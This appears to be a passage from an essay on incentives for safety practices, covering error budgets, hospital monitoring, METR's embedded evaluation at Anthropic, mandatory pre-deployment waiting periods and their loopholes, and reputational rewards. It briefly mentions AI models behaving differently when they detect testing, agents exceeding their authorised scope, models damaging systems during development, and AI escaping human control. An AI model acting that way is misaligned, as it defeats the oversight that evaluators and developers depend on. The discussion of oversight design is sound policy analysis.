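An error budget is a gate that blocks releases only after a service has had problems. Google developed it to settle a recurring conflict between developers, who want to release features, and the engineers who keep its services running. Beyer, Jones and colleagues (2016) explain the method in *Site Reliability Engineering*.

The company first decides how reliable a service has to be. Suppose it should work 99.9% of the time over any four weeks. Four weeks contain 40,320 minutes, so the service has a budget of about 40 minutes of downtime. Developers may use this budget to take the risks that come with new features.

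On day 3, a faulty release takes the service down for 25 minutes, which leaves 15 minutes in the budget. On day 17, another takes it down for 20 minutes, 5 more than the budget has left. Under Google's published example policy, the team now stops all releases except security fixes and fixes for the most urgent problems. It works on reliability until the service is back within its target. The freeze lasts about two weeks, until the first outage is more than four weeks old and no longer counts.

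The budget changes the incentives before the freeze begins. On day 10 the developers know that another bad release could halt their feature work for weeks, so even a developer who cares only about features has a reason to test. The budget measures the resulting outages, so the employer doesn't have to measure the tests themselves, which is the difficulty in the multitask model. The freeze is also automatic, so nobody has to risk their reputation by asking for a delay.

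This works only for failures that users notice quickly. A skipped security review doesn't count against the budget until an attacker finds a vulnerability the review would have caught. The method also works only for failures a company can tolerate, which excludes catastrophes caused by an AI model. A developer could, however, set a budget for smaller incidents, such as an agent exceeding its authorised scope, and halt new features when incidents exceed it.

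Teams can get around an error budget without breaking a rule by describing a feature as an urgent repair, leaving some kinds of outage out of the count or asking for a lower target. At a target of 99.5%, the same service could be down for more than three hours every four weeks. A freeze can also block a team whose own releases were sound, for example when a supplier's fault uses up the budget. Google's accounts describe the method but don't compare similar teams with and without it.

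### Monitoring that wears off

A technical gate is unsuitable for hand washing because a door that stayed locked until a nurse used the sanitiser would eventually keep her from a patient who had stopped breathing. Hospitals can instead monitor whether each person washes their hands. In *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring*, Staats, Dai and colleagues (2017) studied the effect of this monitoring using sensor badges in 71 hospital units over three and a half years.

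Caregivers washed their hands much more often after hospitals began monitoring individuals. The effect varied a lot between units, and it was smaller in the units that needed it most, where people had washed their hands less often. The rate kept rising for a while and then gradually declined.

When several units later stopped the monitoring, the hand-washing rate fell below its original level. If caregivers had formed a habit, they would have kept some of the gain, and if they had responded only to the badges, the rate would have returned to its original level. Caregivers may have come to see hand washing as something they did for the system, and so lost part of their own reason for doing it when the system was removed. The units that stopped may also have differed from the others. For example, their managers may have lost interest in hand hygiene or their staff may have disliked the badges,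 and either could have lowered the rate.

The birth attendants in Uttar Pradesh, by contrast, kept part of their improvement after their coaches left. The coaches had explained the practices and helped with obstacles, which a badge that only counts cannot do. An employer who plans to monitor people for a limited time may therefore do better with a coach than with a sensor, and one who chooses a sensor should expect to pay for it indefinitely.

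### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

Anthropic promised independent evaluators in September 2026. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work, with nearly the same access as employees. SecureBio and Accenture are also evaluators for the company.

Six METR employees have desks and computers at Anthropic's offices and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic says it has no veto over them. But Anthropic can require METR to remove sensitive information in categories agreed in advance, and Anthropic decides what falls into them.

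Three pieces of METR's work from the same autumn show how much the terms can vary. METR (2026) evaluated the model Claude Mythos 5.1 from outside before its release. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) conducted their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an agreement that predated the new policy. METR had much deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

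| | Mythos 5.1, September | Misalignment review, October | Research assessment, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What METR could use** | The model for 10 business days, scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview | The internal version of the Risk Report | Extensive non-public data |
| **Anthropic's power over the text** | Could review and edit it, with METR's approval of the final version | Could veto publication or remove any part | Could remove non-public information |
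| **What happened** | METR approved the final text | Nothing removed, minor changes of wording | Most of the evidence METR found most informative removed |

The evaluators learned more in November, but readers could check less of it. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, and METR was free to publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had removed material and describe most of what was missing. But readers who doubt a conclusion can't examine the strongest evidence for it. Under the old terms, Anthropic had the power to suppress the whole review, but it removed nothing, so its formal powers don't reliably predict how it will use them.

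METR also used its freedom to disagree. Its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted Anthropic's view that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. This public disagreement is the best sign so far that the arrangement can work, since an auditor that only approved its client's claims would be of little use.

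The evaluators cannot stop a release, and Anthropic can end the arrangement. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, partly because METR has no authority that the company could not revoke. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. Gyges also argues that METR is too small, and that it is too close to the people it evaluates to meet the standard for accountants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published the terms of the arrangement, but those terms gave METR no powers of its own. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

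The strongest argument for the arrangement is that tests just before a release come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the models behind the attack on Hugging Face caused the damage during development, so testing the finished version could not have prevented it. A model may also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested, and some risks depend on how well the company monitors its models. Apollo would like to be an embedded evaluator too, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its example is good.

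Someone inside the company could also see whether a deadline had cut an evaluation short, but could not easily tell whether the evaluation had been good enough. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that the science of auditing is less developed than talk of it suggests, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. METR's staff therefore have to decide for themselves what a good evaluation should have included.

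### A minimum time for tests

Evaluators who can observe a rushed test but can't extend it may end up documenting the same problem every few months. Developers could instead fix the length of the test period before anyone knows how the model will perform or when a rival will release its own.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, sets out a detailed version. It concerns use inside the company, which can begin long before a public release. The main steps are as follows:

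1. A legislature sets a minimum wait, at first 10 days and perhaps 90 later, since some problems take longer to appear in more capable models.
2. During training, the developer saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint. It sends an auditor the checkpoint's hash, a short fingerprint computed from the model's weights. Any change to the weights would change the fingerprint, so the auditor can later verify which version the company tested without having a copy.
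3. Until the wait is over, the company may use that checkpoint only for safety tests. It may also continue to train it.
4. In an emergency, the auditor can release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident, for example if a harmful model is already causing damage and the new one could counter it. A public body then confirms or revokes the decision.

The rule would cover a model family once one of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete the waiting period. Much weaker models would be exempt.

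A mandatory wait before launch gives managers less to gain by cutting tests short. When OpenAI squeezed its evaluation of GPT-4o into a week, every further day of tests would have put the launch date at risk. If a 10-day wait were compulsory, a company that stopped testing on day 3 couldn't launch any sooner, so it might as well continue. Testers also wouldn't have to justify the time by predicting what they would find.

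But the rule requires a wait without specifying the tests, so a developer could run a superficial evaluation and wait out the period. It could also label ordinary research as safety testing, which would be easy because the two often involve the same experiments. Or it could understate how capable a model is to keep it outside the rule. annawang proposes a penalty for understating, but the developer would usually be the first to know the model's true capability and could delay finding out. Releasing many slightly better models would be a less effective way to avoid the rule, because each one is compared with the last model that completed the wait, so the small improvements add up.

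Anthropic has started a voluntary trial of a similar idea. Johnson reports that the company will experiment with a two-week delay before using a new frontier model to help train later ones. Its chief executive has proposed a delay of 60 to 90 days for the industry, according to *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), where ASI means artificial superintelligence.

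Two weeks is short by existing standards. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risks. METR received access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release in 2025 and spent three of them on active work. Anthropic's two weeks contain 10 business days, the same number METR had for Mythos 5.1.

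The trial would also be easier to game than a law. Anthropic would decide which models it covers and when the two weeks start. It could start them with an early checkpoint and finish training before they ended, leaving little time to test the final version. It could keep the model out of the training itself but let it write the training code or choose the data. Since the trial is an experiment, the company could also end it without breaking a promise. The embedded evaluators would be well placed to notice most of this, which is a reason to combine the two measures.

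Gould and Bostock estimate how much such waits would slow AI development. In a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, a 60-day wait for each new AI model postpones superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait postpones it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep using the best model they already have, which is only slightly worse. The figures depend on uncertain assumptions about how much AI will speed up research, and they measure the delay to progress, not the effect on safety testing. A 14-day wait could still give testers two weeks they would not otherwise have had, and a company may accept it more readily because it hardly delays progress.

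Others propose different limits. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, consider a cap on the share of computing power used to make models more capable about as good as a wait, or slightly better, and would ideally have both. The cap would slow development immediately, while the wait would have more effect in the long run. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, would let companies use only publicly released models for their research, so that outsiders could see what the companies have. But a company in a hurry to use a model for research would then have a new reason to rush its public release, or might release it at a price that hardly anyone would pay.

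*Beware delaying public deployment* criticises the opposite practice, in which a company postpones only the release and keeps using and developing the model internally. Anthropic did this with Mythos for months. The delay protected customers, but the company's own research could still benefit from the model.

### Do recruits and customers reward safety?

All these measures take up a company's time or limit its freedom, so it helps if somebody rewards the company for accepting them. Amodei (2026) claims in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that this happens. He writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited came because of some responsible practice, and that he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down about this reason. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". He reports that customers and the media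 sometimes have a similar effect, and calls the process a "Race to the Top".

The mechanism is plausible, because few people can do this research and companies compete hard for them. But the evidence is one chief executive's recollections about his own company, and he chose the examples. Mowshowitz notes that candidates have a reason to say the right thing. Someone who wants to fit in at Anthropic may cite its safety work whatever their real motive, which gives the rival a false impression of what recruits want. Amodei's request adds to this problem, because a small favour to a new boss is hard to refuse.

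The spread of frontier safety frameworks is a better test because outsiders can observe it. Competition for staff could explain it, but the promise made in Seoul and the approaching laws may explain it just as well. Anthropic and three other leading developers have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause. If recruits strongly favored such pledges, this should have made recruiting harder for those companies. Anthropic could check whether candidates became less likely to accept its offers after it withdrew its pledge in February 2026.

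Recruits and customers can also reward only what they can see. A job candidate may know that a company has a safety framework or employs well-known safety researchers, but not that its last evaluation ended a week early. Reputation therefore mainly encourages companies to keep the visible promises they already keep most often. Even a business customer that avoids unreliable agents has little reason to pay for lengthy tests of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons.

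These rewards compete with the gains from launching first. Amodei concedes that competition driving "a race to the bottom is very real", and that race is easier to observe than the rewards. If the lawsuits against OpenAI are right, the company shortened its tests of GPT-4o to gain a single day on Google. An early launch raises sales within days, while a reputation for caution takes years to build and may not last if the company loses its technical lead. Amodei also writes that the race to the top works better for the company in front, so even a cautious developer has a reason to hurry.

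Publicly supporting caution now also carries a legal risk. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that statements by the companies' leaders in favour of slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Antitrust law exists to stop companies from agreeing to give customers less, and a joint slowdown could look like that to a subscriber.

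The suit leaves a company free to delay a model on its own, as Anthropic has done. But the company takes a legal risk if it urges rivals to do the same, which is how a race to the top is supposed to spread. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow exemption for talks about safety, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Even if the subscribers lose, a careful company lawyer may advise executives to say less about slowing down, since those who never supported a slowdown have no such statements to explain.

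### Strength of evidence and costs

The table ranks the measures by how good the evidence is that they get people to do the safety step, not by how much harm they prevent, which few of the studies measured.

| | Measure | Best evidence | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gate that blocks the work | Randomised trial with nearly 2,000 clinicians | Delays to urgent treatment or urgent fixes |
| 2 | Electronic monitoring of individuals | 71 hospital units over three and a half years | Loss of privacy, permanent expense, and a fall below the old level if it stops |
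| 3 | Required two-factor login | Uptake before and after at GitHub | Locked accounts, and resentment among volunteers |
| 4 | Warnings during code review | Before and after at Facebook, with a survey at Google | Alarm fatigue if too many warnings are wrong |
| 5 | Default block on leaked keys | Counts of leaks, with no comparison group | False alarms, and misplaced trust in the block |
| 6 | Error budget | Companies' descriptions of their own practice | Features held up, sometimes because of another team's fault |
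| 7 | Embedded evaluators | One company's arrangement, a few months old | Staff time, and the risk that secrets leak |
| 8 | Fixed waiting period | A forecasting model and a trial that has barely begun | Slower research, and delay in an emergency |
| 9 | Reputation with recruits and customers | A chief executive's account | Attention goes to visible steps, and joint appeals carry legal risk |

Some of these rankings are close. Required two-factor login produced a larger change than monitoring did, and would rank higher if GitHub had left a random group of users without the requirement. The measures AI developers are trying rank near the bottom mainly because they are new. A waiting period is also a gate, so the Philadelphia trial gives some reason to expect companies would respect one if they couldn't lift it themselves. But the gate in that trial automatically detected a dangerous pair of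 drugs, and no program can yet detect an inadequate evaluation.

A team tired of false alarms will want fewer, stricter checks, but each strict check is more likely to hold up an urgent fix. The override rate can help a manager decide how many checks to have and how strict to make them. If people override nine warnings in ten, most of the warnings are probably worthless, or people have stopped reading them. If nobody overrides a gate, it may be working as intended, or it may be so hard to override that people have given up on work they should have done. The manager has to look at a few of the blocked cases to know which.
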